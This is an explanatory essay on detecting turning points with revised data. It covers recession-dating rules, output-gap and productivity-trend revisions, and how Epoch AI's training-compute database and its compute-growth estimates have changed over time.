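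The original test, by Diebold and Rudebusch, put the leading index at a disadvantage. It used the index as first published but took past industrial production from the final vintage, so the benchmark included revisions that were not available at the time. McGuckin and Ozyildirim did the same with their measure of activity. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, used real-time data for every input and found that from 1989 to 2009 the index cut the squared error of industrial production forecasts by 7 to 15 per cent across three horizons. The gain was statistically significant at all three, but only at one month ahead when they switched past production to the final vintage. The journal version of their paper, *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), calls the practice of mixing real-time and final data "popular but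 unrealistic".

So the index probably has some real-time value for forecasting industrial production, at least since 1989. But Heij and colleagues found no gain for the broader measure of activity. They point out that many of McGuckin and Ozyildirim's equations forecast growth over a period that had already partly passed, which makes the task easier.

### Two methods for dating recessions

*A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods* (Chauvet and Piger, 2008) tested two methods of calling recessions on about thirty years of saved data vintages. Both methods use the four monthly series that the NBER committee watches most closely: employment, industrial production, real income, and real manufacturing and trade sales.

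One method uses counting rules to find the local highs and lows in each series and then look for dates around which they cluster. It needs no statistical model of the economy, but it cannot identify a high until some lower months have followed.

The other method, a Markov-switching model, assumes that the economy is in one of two states, expansion or recession, with a fixed chance of switching each month. The model extracts the movement that the four series share and uses it to calculate the probability of a recession. Chauvet and Piger called a recession only after that probability had stayed above 80 per cent for three months in a row.

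A simplified version with one series and invented numbers shows why this takes time. Suppose monthly growth averages 0.3 per cent in expansions and −0.3 per cent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. An expansion has a 2 per cent chance of ending each month, and a recession a 10 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, each new reading multiplies the odds of a recession by

exp[(−0.6 × reading) / 0.09]

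A reading of −0.3 therefore multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. If the economy was certainly expanding last month, the probability of a recession is 2 per cent before the new reading and 13 per cent after it. Further readings of −0.3 raise it to 54, 88, 97 and 98 per cent. The recession call comes once the data for the fifth bad month are published.

If the statisticians later revise the first reading from −0.3 to +0.1, the probability after three months falls from 88 to 62 per cent, which is below the threshold. A test on the revised data would start the three-month count later than a forecaster would have at the time.

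In Chauvet and Piger's test, both methods identified the NBER's turning points accurately and gave no false alarms. They were considerably faster than the NBER committee at identifying troughs, when recessions end, especially the Markov-switching model. They did not have a similar advantage at peaks, when recessions begin. In an earlier test by Chauvet and Piger (2003), a similar model identified both peaks and troughs faster than the committee, but with a few false alarms.

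The clean record is encouraging, but those thirty years contain only four recessions. The model also had an advantage over the leading index, because the committee bases its dates largely on the same four series the model uses.

### A GDP rule with a perfect record

Sikand and Zhang, writing in May 2026, tried to do the same job with GDP alone. Their rule has four steps:

1. Smooth quarterly real GDP with a moving average.
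2. Transform the result with a formula that ranges from a logarithm to no change in shape.
3. Measure how far the result has fallen below its highest value in the last one to six quarters.
4. Signal a recession when the fall exceeds a threshold, and do not signal another until the measure has returned to zero.

Sikand and Zhang combined 4,356 versions of the measure with 2,500 thresholds to make about 10.9 million possible rules. Of these, 137,457 identified all 12 US recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm. They kept the two that best combined short delays with consistent ones. One uses logarithms and a threshold of 0.0015, so it signals a recession when smoothed GDP drops by about 0.15 per cent from the previous quarter. Its average delay was 3.17 months, with a standard deviation of 2.11. The other was slightly faster but less consistent, with an average delay of 2.92 months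 and a standard deviation of 2.29. The two delays average 3.04 months, about half the committee's delay since 1979.

Sikand and Zhang selected the rules behind these figures because the rules fit the past, which is the same problem as with the leading index. They repeated the selection with shorter samples to test such rules on recessions that had not been used to select them.

| Data used for selection | Rules selected | Recessions in the later data | Average delay in the later data | False alarms |
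|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–2021 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1947–2014 | 5 | 1 | 1 month | 0 |
| 1947–2004 | 1 | 2 | −5.5 months | 4 |

The rule from the shortest sample had looked the best, with an average delay of one month and a standard deviation of one month over ten recessions. After 2004 it gave four false alarms and signalled the two real recessions an average of 5.5 months early. Since the reported standard deviation was about 3.5 months, both signals must have come at least two months early. The COVID-19 pandemic, which GDP data from 2019 could not have revealed, caused one of those recessions. That signal was therefore luck, and it would be fairer to count five false alarms and one detection.

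Real-time data also don't cover the whole sample. The Philadelphia Fed's first vintage is from November 1965, after four of the 12 recessions had ended, so only revised figures exist for those four. Sikand and Zhang describe their GDP series as a series of first releases. If the rule compares the first release for one quarter with the first release for another, a routine revision to the level of GDP between the two releases could look like a fall, because the threshold is only 0.15 per cent.

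Sikand and Zhang's chart of past recessions should not be read as a record of warnings either. It shows the probability of a recession rising before each one began, even though the rules signal about three months late on average. The reason is that the formula works backwards from the date of the signal:

P(recession began before t) = 1 − Φ((d − t − μ)/σ)

Here d is the date of the signal, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of past delays, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the day of the signal, t equals d, and the first rule gives a 93 per cent probability that a recession has already begun. The formula gives lower probabilities for earlier months, but nobody could have calculated them before the signal came.

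Sikand and Zhang did not run their rules on revised GDP, so their results do not show how much revisions matter. They cite 2020 work by Crump, Giannone and Lucca in which some recessions appeared or disappeared as GDP estimates changed. In a later case, official figures in July 2022 showed that US output had shrunk at annual rates of 1.6 per cent in the first quarter and 0.9 per cent in the second, which met a popular rule of thumb for a recession, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The BEA later revised the second quarter to slight growth, and the NBER has not dated a recession to that year. A test on revised data would count the rule as correct for 2022, although it gave a false alarm at the time.

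### The price of an earlier alarm

A forecaster who waits gets new data and better versions of the old data. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (Chauvet and Hamilton, 2005) reconstructed the recession calls that its models would have produced from the data as originally released. Waiting for one more quarter of GDP or one more month of the monthly series reduced the risk of a wrong call.

How long to wait depends on the costs of each kind of mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs F, and staying silent during a recession costs M. If the probability of a recession is p, an alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of silence, pM, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p)F. This gives

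p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 80 per cent, the level Chauvet and Piger used, if a false alarm is four times as bad as failing to signal a recession, and 20 per cent if failing to signal one is four times as bad as a false alarm. In the simplified model above, the 20 per cent threshold would trigger an alarm after two bad months and the 80 per cent threshold after three, even without the requirement that the probability stay high.

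Heij and colleagues found this trade-off when they turned their growth forecasts into recession probabilities. A plain regression on the ten components of the leading index gave the strongest warnings, with an average probability of 46 per cent during recessions, but it gave the most false signals. The other methods gave probabilities of about 25 per cent or less even in the middle of the 2008 recession. All of them missed the 2001 recession and the early stage of the 2008 one.

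Sikand and Zhang measure the trade-off differently, by comparing each rule's average delay with how much the delay varies. They don't claim to know which balance a policymaker would prefer, so they keep only rules whose delays have a standard deviation below three months, which favours consistency over speed. Their comparison also leaves out the harm done by false alarms, because none of the rules produced any in the data used to select them.

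### If the revised data are closer to the truth

A good detector should find real recessions, and revised data describe the economy better than first releases do, so it is sound to define the event with later data. Chauvet and Piger, as well as Sikand and Zhang, judged their methods against the NBER's recession dates, which its committee sets with hindsight. Heij and colleagues judged their forecasts against the final vintage of the data.

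Even then, the vintage used to evaluate forecasts can change which model looks better, at least over short horizons, as Robertson and Tallman (1998) found with the leading index. Heij and colleagues add that first releases can be a sensible forecasting target for some users, because financial markets react to them. Unlike recessions, changes in the productivity trend have no agreed dates set by a committee.

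But the objection does not justify using revised data as the detector's input. A forecaster in October 2008 wanted to know the true state of the economy but had only the October 2008 vintage of the data. Testing a method on later data measures how well it would work if statisticians made no errors and finished their work immediately.

Using revised data can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong threshold. First releases of US output growth vary less than later values, so they tend to understate sharp falls. A threshold based on revised growth may require a fall so deep that first releases do not show it until the recession is well under way.

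## The output gap and the productivity acceleration of the 1990s

A recession shows up in output within a few quarters, but a change in an economy's long-run growth rate is harder to spot because ordinary swings from year to year can be as large as the change. Economists face this problem whenever they estimate the output gap, the difference between actual output and its trend, or potential, level. If output is 98 and the trend is 100, the gap is −2 per cent, and a central bank may want to stimulate the economy. Economists can't observe the trend, so they have to estimate it from the output figures, and overestimating it by two points makes the estimated gap two points too low.

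### Separating revised data from later observations

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much estimates of the US gap changed as time passed, and why. (The paper appeared in a journal the following year.) They took eight standard methods of splitting output into a trend and a cycle and applied them to Croushore and Stark's vintages. For every quarter from 1966 to 1997, they made three estimates with each method:

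- The real-time estimate uses the vintage available in that quarter.
- The quasi-real estimate uses the final vintage, from early 2000, cut off after that quarter.
- The final estimate uses the whole of the final vintage.

The real-time and quasi-real estimates cover the same quarters, so they differ only because the data were revised. The final estimates use the same revised data as the quasi-real ones but add later quarters, which change the estimated trend. The table gives the results for four of the methods, in percentage points of output. It measures the typical size of the revisions by their root mean square.

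| Trend | Standard deviation of final gap | Total revision | Due to revised data | Due to later observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve (Hodrick–Prescott filter) | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.06 | 2.63 |
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 4.34 |

Later observations account for 72 to 82 per cent of the total squared revision with these methods. Revised data account for 8 to 13 per cent with three of them and 38 per cent with the broken line. The shares do not add up to exactly 100 per cent because the two kinds of revision sometimes reinforce and sometimes offset each other.

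With six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. The real-time estimate had the wrong sign in 22 per cent of quarters with the best method and 49 per cent with the worst two. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the straight-line method showed an extremely depressed economy in real time, but the final estimate for that quarter is roughly zero. The Federal Reserve staff's estimates were no better. Revisions to them for the 1980s and early 1990s had a typical size of 2.84 points, while the gap itself had a standard deviation of 2.44.

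The broken line had the smallest revisions partly because Orphanides and van Norden chose the break date themselves. They set the break at the end of 1973 and included it in estimates from 1977, since they judged that no economist could reasonably have introduced it earlier. Statistical tests for the break led them to similar conclusions. So even this method could not include a change that later looked obvious until about three years after it happened.

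Revised data mattered more in one of the other four methods, a model by Gerlach and Smets that also uses inflation to estimate the gap. Data revisions typically changed its estimates by 2.05 points, about as much as re-estimating the model's parameters did. Those parameters were very unstable, so small changes in the data could probably move the estimated gap a long way. The two models that used inflation were no more reliable than the simpler models they extended, even though inflation tends to rise when output is above potential and should therefore help in theory.

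Large revisions also affect forecasts that use the gap. Orphanides and van Norden found in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* that many final estimates of the gap appear to predict inflation quite well, but real-time estimates from the same methods do much worse.

### Why a trend is least certain at its latest point

Suppose productivity has grown by 1 per cent a year for a long time and the newest reading is 3 per cent. Even if that reading is exact, it may reflect one good year, after which growth returns to 1 per cent, or the first year of a faster trend. Both explanations fit this year's figure equally well and differ only in what they predict for the following years, so measuring this year more accurately can't show which is right.

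Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, express the problem as a model with two equations:

growth this year = trend + temporary shock

trend this year = trend last year + trend shock

Under this model, the best estimate of the trend follows a simple updating rule, known as the Kalman filter:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

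The gain, λ, is the fraction of each surprise that a forecaster should treat as lasting. It depends on φ, the variance of the trend shocks divided by the variance of the temporary ones:

λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

Edge and colleagues use a gain of 0.115 for yearly productivity data. This corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so temporary shocks dominate.

In the example, the first reading of 3 per cent raises the estimated trend from 1 to 1.23 per cent. If growth stays at 3 per cent, the estimate reaches 1.43 per cent after the second year and 1.61 after the third. It gets halfway to the new trend only in the sixth year. With a higher gain, a forecaster would react faster but would also react more to a single good year. With a gain of 0.219, the highest that Edge and colleagues tried, one good year would raise the estimate to 1.44 per cent.

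For a year in the middle of the series, an analyst has readings from both before and after it, but the latest year has no later readings, however good the data are. In this model, a long run of later readings cuts the variance of the error to 1/(2 − λ) of what it was when the year was the latest one. With a gain λ of 0.115, that is 53 per cent.

### The productivity acceleration in successive vintages

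US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by an average of 1.4 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995. Economists now agree that trend growth rose after that, mainly because computer chip prices began to fall faster and businesses bought more equipment that used chips. Productivity growth had returned to nearly 3 per cent by the late 1990s.

The official productivity data were confusing at the time. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) tracks the revisions. Figures published during the first three quarters of 1995 suggested that productivity was accelerating that year. By the middle of 1996, statisticians had cut the 1995 growth figure to less than 1 per cent, which implied a slowdown. They later revised growth in 1996 upward. In the vintages that Edge and colleagues collected, it was 0.7 per cent as of January 1997, 1.3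 per cent a year later and 2.5 per cent the year after that.

Anderson and Kliesen conclude that the published data first showed signs of the 1995–96 acceleration in the third quarter of 1997 and did not clearly support it until mid-1998. Services accounted for a large part of the delay. Early data showed no improvement in productivity growth in services, but by 2005 the official figures showed that its trend rate had more than doubled around 1995. Statisticians get good data on services later than on manufacturing, so early estimates for services rely more on extrapolation.

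The decision in 1999 to count software as investment also raised measured productivity growth, especially outside manufacturing. It was part of a wider revision. According to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the revision's changes of method added 0.4 points a year to output growth in 1987–1994 but only 0.2 points in 1995–1998. They therefore raised measured growth in both periods but slightly reduced the difference between them.

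Figures for the earlier slowdown were no more stable. The first estimate of productivity growth in 1973 was about 3 per cent. Later editions cut the estimate sharply, but revisions began to raise it again in the late 1980s. By 2005 it was higher than the first estimate, so the 1973 figure could no longer be used as evidence of the slowdown.

### How slowly forecasters changed their minds

Edge and colleagues compared published forecasts of long-run productivity growth with estimates from their updating rule. The forecasts came from the CEA, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The table shows the forecasts from the start of each year and the rule's estimates with real-time and with revised data, all in per cent.

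| Year | CBO | CEA | SPF | Rule, real-time data | Rule, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The forecasters hardly changed their estimates until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. With real-time data, the rule's estimates follow the same path, including the dip in 1997. With revised data, they rise gently throughout, very unlike the forecasters' estimates.

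Revisions caused most of the jump in 2000. Under the rule, the new reading of 2.8 per cent for 1999 alone would have raised an estimate of 1.4 per cent by only about 0.16 points. The estimate rose by 0.5 points because statisticians had also raised growth for many earlier years. Respondents to the SPF said that the 1999 revision had raised their long-run growth estimates by about 0.2 points on average.

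Even with better data, the rule would have been slow to detect the acceleration. In the last column of the table, which uses the February 2004 vintage, the estimated trend rises by only 0.1 points between 1995 and 1999. The rule treats most of each surprise as temporary, so it takes several years of good growth to move the estimate much.

Forecasters had been just as slow to recognize a slowdown in the 1970s. The CEA lowered its estimate of trend growth from 2.8 per cent in 1970 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to recognize the full size of that slowdown.

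Some policymakers did see the 1990s acceleration early by looking beyond the aggregate data. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, gave more weight to reports from individual industries and to productivity in the corporate sector, which statisticians measure better. He later said that orders for high-tech equipment had picked up as early as 1993. Greenspan was right, but Anderson and Kliesen's account of the Federal Reserve's meetings shows that other officials had earlier relied on similar evidence and been wrong. In 1983 several officials thought that their staff were underestimating productivity growth, and one argued from changes in staffing and work rules that the trend was about 2 per cent rather than 1. In 1992 a staff economist recalled that talk of a 2 per cent trend in the early 1980s had ended in disappointment.

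### When a test would have found the break

The acceleration appears as a break in a two-segment trend fitted to the logarithm of productivity. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews what were then recent methods for testing for a break without assuming its date, estimating the date, and putting a confidence interval around it. The test compares the data before and after every possible date and keeps the strongest result. Because the strongest of many results can look significant by chance, the test needs a stricter threshold than one for a date chosen in advance.

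Hansen applied these methods to productivity in durable-goods manufacturing and found evidence of a break in the mid-1990s. The monthly series ends in April 2001, according to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*, so it includes about five years of data after the acceleration. A test on a single vintage from 2001 cannot show what the same test would have found in 1997 or 1999.

The next table shows a simpler, rough calculation using the vintages in Edge and colleagues' paper, which give yearly growth for the whole nonfarm business sector from 1990 onwards. It compares average growth in 1990–1995 with average growth from 1996 to the last year in each vintage. The fourth column divides the difference by its standard error. With so few yearly figures, this ratio has to exceed about 2.2 to 2.6, depending on the vintage, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The last column shows the change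 in average growth that fits best when its date can vary, with at least two years on each side.

| Vintage (January) | Growth 1990–95 (%) | Growth from 1996 (%) | Difference ÷ standard error | Best-fitting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.88 | 0.70 | −0.15 | Slowdown from 1993 |
| 1998 | 0.85 | 1.60 | 0.85 | Slowdown from 1993 |
| 1999 | 0.92 | 2.00 | 1.58 | Acceleration from 1996 |
| 2000 | 1.55 | 2.55 | 1.41 | Acceleration from 1996 |
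| 2001 | 1.48 | 2.86 | 2.16 | Acceleration from 1998 |
| 2002 | 1.48 | 2.42 | 1.83 | Acceleration from 1996 |
| 2003 | 1.48 | 2.63 | 1.80 | Acceleration from 1996 |
| 2004 | 1.43 | 2.93 | 2.55 | Acceleration from 2002 |

The acceleration first appears as the best fit in January 1999, but the difference does not become significant until January 2004, eight years after growth picked up, and then only for an analyst who had chosen 1996 as the break date beforehand. An analyst who searched for the date would need a ratio of roughly 3. In the 2004 vintage, a break in 2002 has a ratio of 3.7 because growth was exceptionally high in the two years after the 2001 recession. The analyst would correctly conclude that productivity had accelerated, but would date the change six years too late.

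The revision that most impressed forecasters did little to make the break in growth clearer. Between the 1999 and 2000 vintages, average growth rose by more than half a percentage point both before and after 1996, and the difference between the two periods shrank slightly. A revision can therefore change the estimated growth rate a lot without providing clearer evidence that growth changed.

Running the same search on the 2004 vintage, cut off at each earlier date, tests whether the revisions delayed detection. The best fit is again a slowdown from 1993 with data up to 1997, but changes to an acceleration from 1996 with data up to 1998. The acceleration therefore appears in the revised data in the same January as in the real-time data, with a lower ratio (1.14 instead of 1.58).

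These series are very short. They leave out the slow growth between 1973 and 1989. Including those years would help to estimate the earlier average more precisely and might have made the change significant sooner. But a series that goes back further can include both the fall in productivity growth in the 1970s and the rise in the 1990s, and a test that allows only one change is not well suited to such a series. Edge and colleagues ran a single-break test on 1948–2003 and got a p-value of about 10 per cent for the nonfarm sector and 1 per cent for a wider measure that includes farming.

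### What exact data would and would not settle

A shift in trend productivity growth takes years to detect because growth varies so much from year to year. According to Edge and colleagues, the standard deviation of yearly growth is about as large as the shifts in its trend. Suppose the two are equal, the old average is known exactly and there is no measurement error. The average of m new years then has a standard error of 1/√m times the shift, so the measured shift will on average be √m standard errors, or two after four years and three after nine.

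Measuring productivity more often would do little to shorten this. Average growth over four years, measured in logarithms, depends only on productivity at the start and end of the period, so monthly figures in between do not change the average.

Later data also help more in establishing that a break occurred than in dating it exactly. Whether the acceleration began in 1996 or 1997 depends on whether growth in 1996 was closer to the old average or the new one. More years of data make both averages more precise, but once they are precise enough, another decade adds almost nothing to that comparison. If growth in 1996 had fallen halfway between the two, the date would have remained ambiguous.

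An analyst who dates a recent acceleration should therefore report a range of dates and expect that range to change even if the existing data are never revised. This also applies to the 2024 acceleration in AI scores, although the many new models released each year can provide more independent readings than productivity data do.

### Whether real-time estimates have improved

Edge and Rudd argued in 2016 that the Federal Reserve's estimates of the output gap had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* agrees in part, since the estimates of the 1980s were too low on average and that bias has gone. But the measured improvement depends on which vintage is treated as final. It is much smaller with a vintage that includes the changes the Federal Reserve made to its view of earlier years after the global financial crisis. Revisions to the estimates are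 still as large as the gap. This is a strong reply, because a test that uses too early a vintage treats estimates as settled when they just haven't been revised yet.

*Following the Trend*, by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, uses a dynamic factor model, which extracts the movement that many economic series share, and allows long-run growth to change. They report that the model detects shifts in long-run growth promptly and reliably on real-time data. This is plausible, because other series can help show whether a good year is just part of an ordinary recovery. However, Orphanides and van Norden's experience with inflation suggests that an extra series helps only if its relationship with the trend is stable enough to estimate.

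The most recent test, by Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, covers productivity itself. Their model combines several releases of each figure and allows revisions to contain both news and noise. It gives relatively little weight to first releases and more to revisions published a year or more later. A similar model that used only the final release largely missed the fall in trend growth to near zero around 1980 and much of the recovery that followed.

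Goto and colleagues then measured how fast uncertainty about one year's trend shrinks. They set the error variance of a forecast made a year ahead at 100. For yearly growth in output per hour, knowing the model's parameters reduced the variance to 97, and adding every release for the year itself reduced it to 67. Twelve more years of data cut it to 26. For a broader measure that also accounts for capital, the corresponding figures were 92, 78 and 36. The model's real-time estimates still tended to show turning points late, most visibly the one around 2001.

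## Training-compute trends in Epoch AI's model database

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts use it to date changes in the pace of AI progress because estimates of it cover seven decades and almost every kind of AI system. Their main source is Epoch AI's model database, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) first compiled for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. That paper proposed breaks in the trend near 2010 and 2015, and later work on the same database added one in 2018.

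### How entries arrive and change

Epoch AI's *Database updates* says that staff add entries almost every day. Some are new models, and others are older ones only recently identified as notable. Staff enter the easily found facts at once but may leave the compute figure blank until they have time to work it out. In November 2026, 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38 per cent) had a compute figure, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. A model can therefore be in the database for a long time before it appears on a chart of training compute.

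A script refreshes citation counts at the start of each month, so an old model can become notable at any update. Release dates can also change, because staff enter 1 July when they know only the year, and a better source can later move the date by up to six months.

An older Epoch AI guide describes how staff make corrections. Someone comments on a doubtful cell, and staff overwrite it once they settle on a better value. If they know a value is wrong but have no replacement, they mark the entry "Wrong", which removes it from the list of notable models.

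Epoch AI replaces its public data file with a new copy every day. Each entry has a "last modified" date, which shows that something changed but not what.

### One late entry and the frontier label

In July 2026 Epoch AI still defined a frontier model as one in the top 10 by training compute when it came out. By late November it had narrowed this to the top 5. Under either rule, whether a model counts as frontier depends on which older models the database contains.

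The table ranks the largest models up to 19 October 2017, using the values Epoch AI published in December 2026 with its chart of growth since 2010. The four AlphaGo programs are versions of DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go.

| Rank | Model | Release | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GNMT | Sep 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | NASv3 | Nov 2016 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | AlphaGo Lee | Jan 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
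| 4 | JFT | Jul 2017 | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 6 | OpenAI TI7 | Aug 2017 | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 7 | Libratus | Aug 2017 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 | Xception | Oct 2016 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 9 | AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | AlphaGo Master | Oct 2017 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |

Suppose staff add an overlooked model from September 2017 that was trained with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It takes eighth place, and AlphaGo Master drops to eleventh, so it no longer counts as a frontier model under the top-10 rule even though its own entry hasn't changed. Under the top-5 rule, adding an overlooked model with 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP would remove AlphaGo Zero from the frontier in the same way.

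The margins are also much smaller than the errors in the estimates. AlphaGo Zero is ahead of the next model by 8 per cent, while even the database's most reliable class of estimates can be off by a factor of three.

Individual labels are therefore fragile, but the growth rate of the group changes little with the choice of cut-off. In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated its analysis with every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and growth since 2010 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

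### How to estimate compute that nobody has reported

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One counts the operations. For the type of network behind most language models, a common approximation is

compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

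Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs.

Both methods can be used to estimate the training compute of Meta's Llama 2-70B. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained once on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³. Meta also reported that training took 1,720,320 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations, about 8 per cent less.

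Few recent frontier models are well documented. For example, Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-4's training time and hardware from secondhand reports. The resulting training-compute estimate, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, is in the "Speculative" class, whose 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction.

When even secondhand reports are scarce, staff can work backwards from test scores. They take models with known compute, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test, and read off the compute that matches the new model's score. Suppose the curve for one test is

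score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − 24)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute. A model that scores 88 per cent then gets an estimate of 10²⁵ operations. If the testers correct the score to 92 per cent, the estimate rises to 1.7 × 10²⁵. The same four-point correction in the middle of the curve, from 50 to 54 per cent, would raise the estimate by only a fifth, because the curve is steeper there.

Some compute estimates are based on test scores, so correcting a score in one dataset can change a compute estimate in another, and then a compute trend. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these estimates when studying how scores depend on compute, since the scores were used to produce them.

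### What has happened to the old values

Saved copies of the data file would show which values have changed. Epoch AI's older guide mentions a script that saved the main table to the group's Google Drive on the first of each month, but the public can download only the current file. An outside copy, DataHub's *All AI Models*, is also a single version.

Published figures allow a partial comparison. In 2018, OpenAI estimated the compute used for well-known systems in its own study. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the technical part of that study, includes many of the calculations, which were intended to be accurate within a factor of two or three. The next table shows its results, converted to operations, beside the December 2026 values.

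| Model | OpenAI, 2018 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 |
| DQN | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7.7 |
| VGG16 | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 |
| Xception | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 |
| Neural architecture search (NASv3) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| GNMT | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 1.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 1.4 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.005 |

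Six of the eight pairs agree within a factor of 1.5, which is good for figures that two groups published eight years apart. The main exception is AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI estimated used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, while the current values give a ratio of only 1,400.

Two groups disagree about AlphaGo Zero's training compute, and the database's own estimate has also changed. In 2022, a reader of *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, a blog version of an appendix by Sevilla and colleagues, commented that their spreadsheet showed AlphaGo Zero as the largest model from October 2017 until August 2021. Unless the estimates for GPT-3 and Jurassic-1-Jumbo have also changed, AlphaGo Zero's must then have been between GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, the model that overtook it. The current estimate is about 500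 times lower. The estimate for AlphaGo Master has fallen by a similar factor, and the model's date has moved from January to October 2017.

The lower figure for AlphaGo Zero probably reflects a different definition, which counts the updates to the network but leaves out the millions of games the program played against itself to learn. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that simulating those games took most of its compute. DeepMind reported updating the network with 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions. One pass through the network takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, and training on a position takes three times as many. Multiplying these numbers gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, the database's current value.

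Either definition is defensible, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how much computing DeepMind paid for needs the higher figure.

### From 3.4 months to about six

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An earlier version of the post, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, gave 3.5 months, compared with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips. The later version gives two years for Moore's law but still has the original date, 16 May 2018.

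The table puts the main estimates since then in the same units.

| Published | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, OpenAI | 15 large systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 |
| 2021, Lyzhov | Largest systems | 2018–2020 | Under 1.4× | Over 24 |
| 2022, Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 333 notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 |
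| 2024, Epoch AI | Top 10 at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 |
| 2026, Epoch AI | Models in the chart since 2010 | 2010–2026 | 4.4× | 5.6 |
| 2026, Epoch AI | Top 5 language models | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 |

The fall in estimated growth from 11.5 to 4.4 times a year came mainly from including later models, and new estimates for old models contributed little. Sevilla and colleagues checked this by limiting their own data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaZero in December 2017. With 31 models, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. Extending the period to February 2022 raised it to 5.7 months.

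It is harder to tell whether the pace changed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months before AlphaZero and 4.5 months after it, yet 5.7 months for the whole period. Growth over the whole period can be slower than in both parts only if the fitted level drops between them. Their line for the first period reaches 10²¹ operations at the end of 2017, and the line for the next period starts at 5 × 10¹⁹. Typical training runs did not shrink twentyfold that month, so the later sample probably contains a larger share of small models. If so, neither of the two shorter-period rates is a reliable measure of pace.

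The same problem has grown as Epoch AI has added models to the database. The 2022 paper used 98 models from 2010 to early 2022, leaving out a few with unusually little compute. The December 2026 table has about 250 models from the same years. The number from the AlexNet-to-AlphaZero period has risen from 31 to 73.

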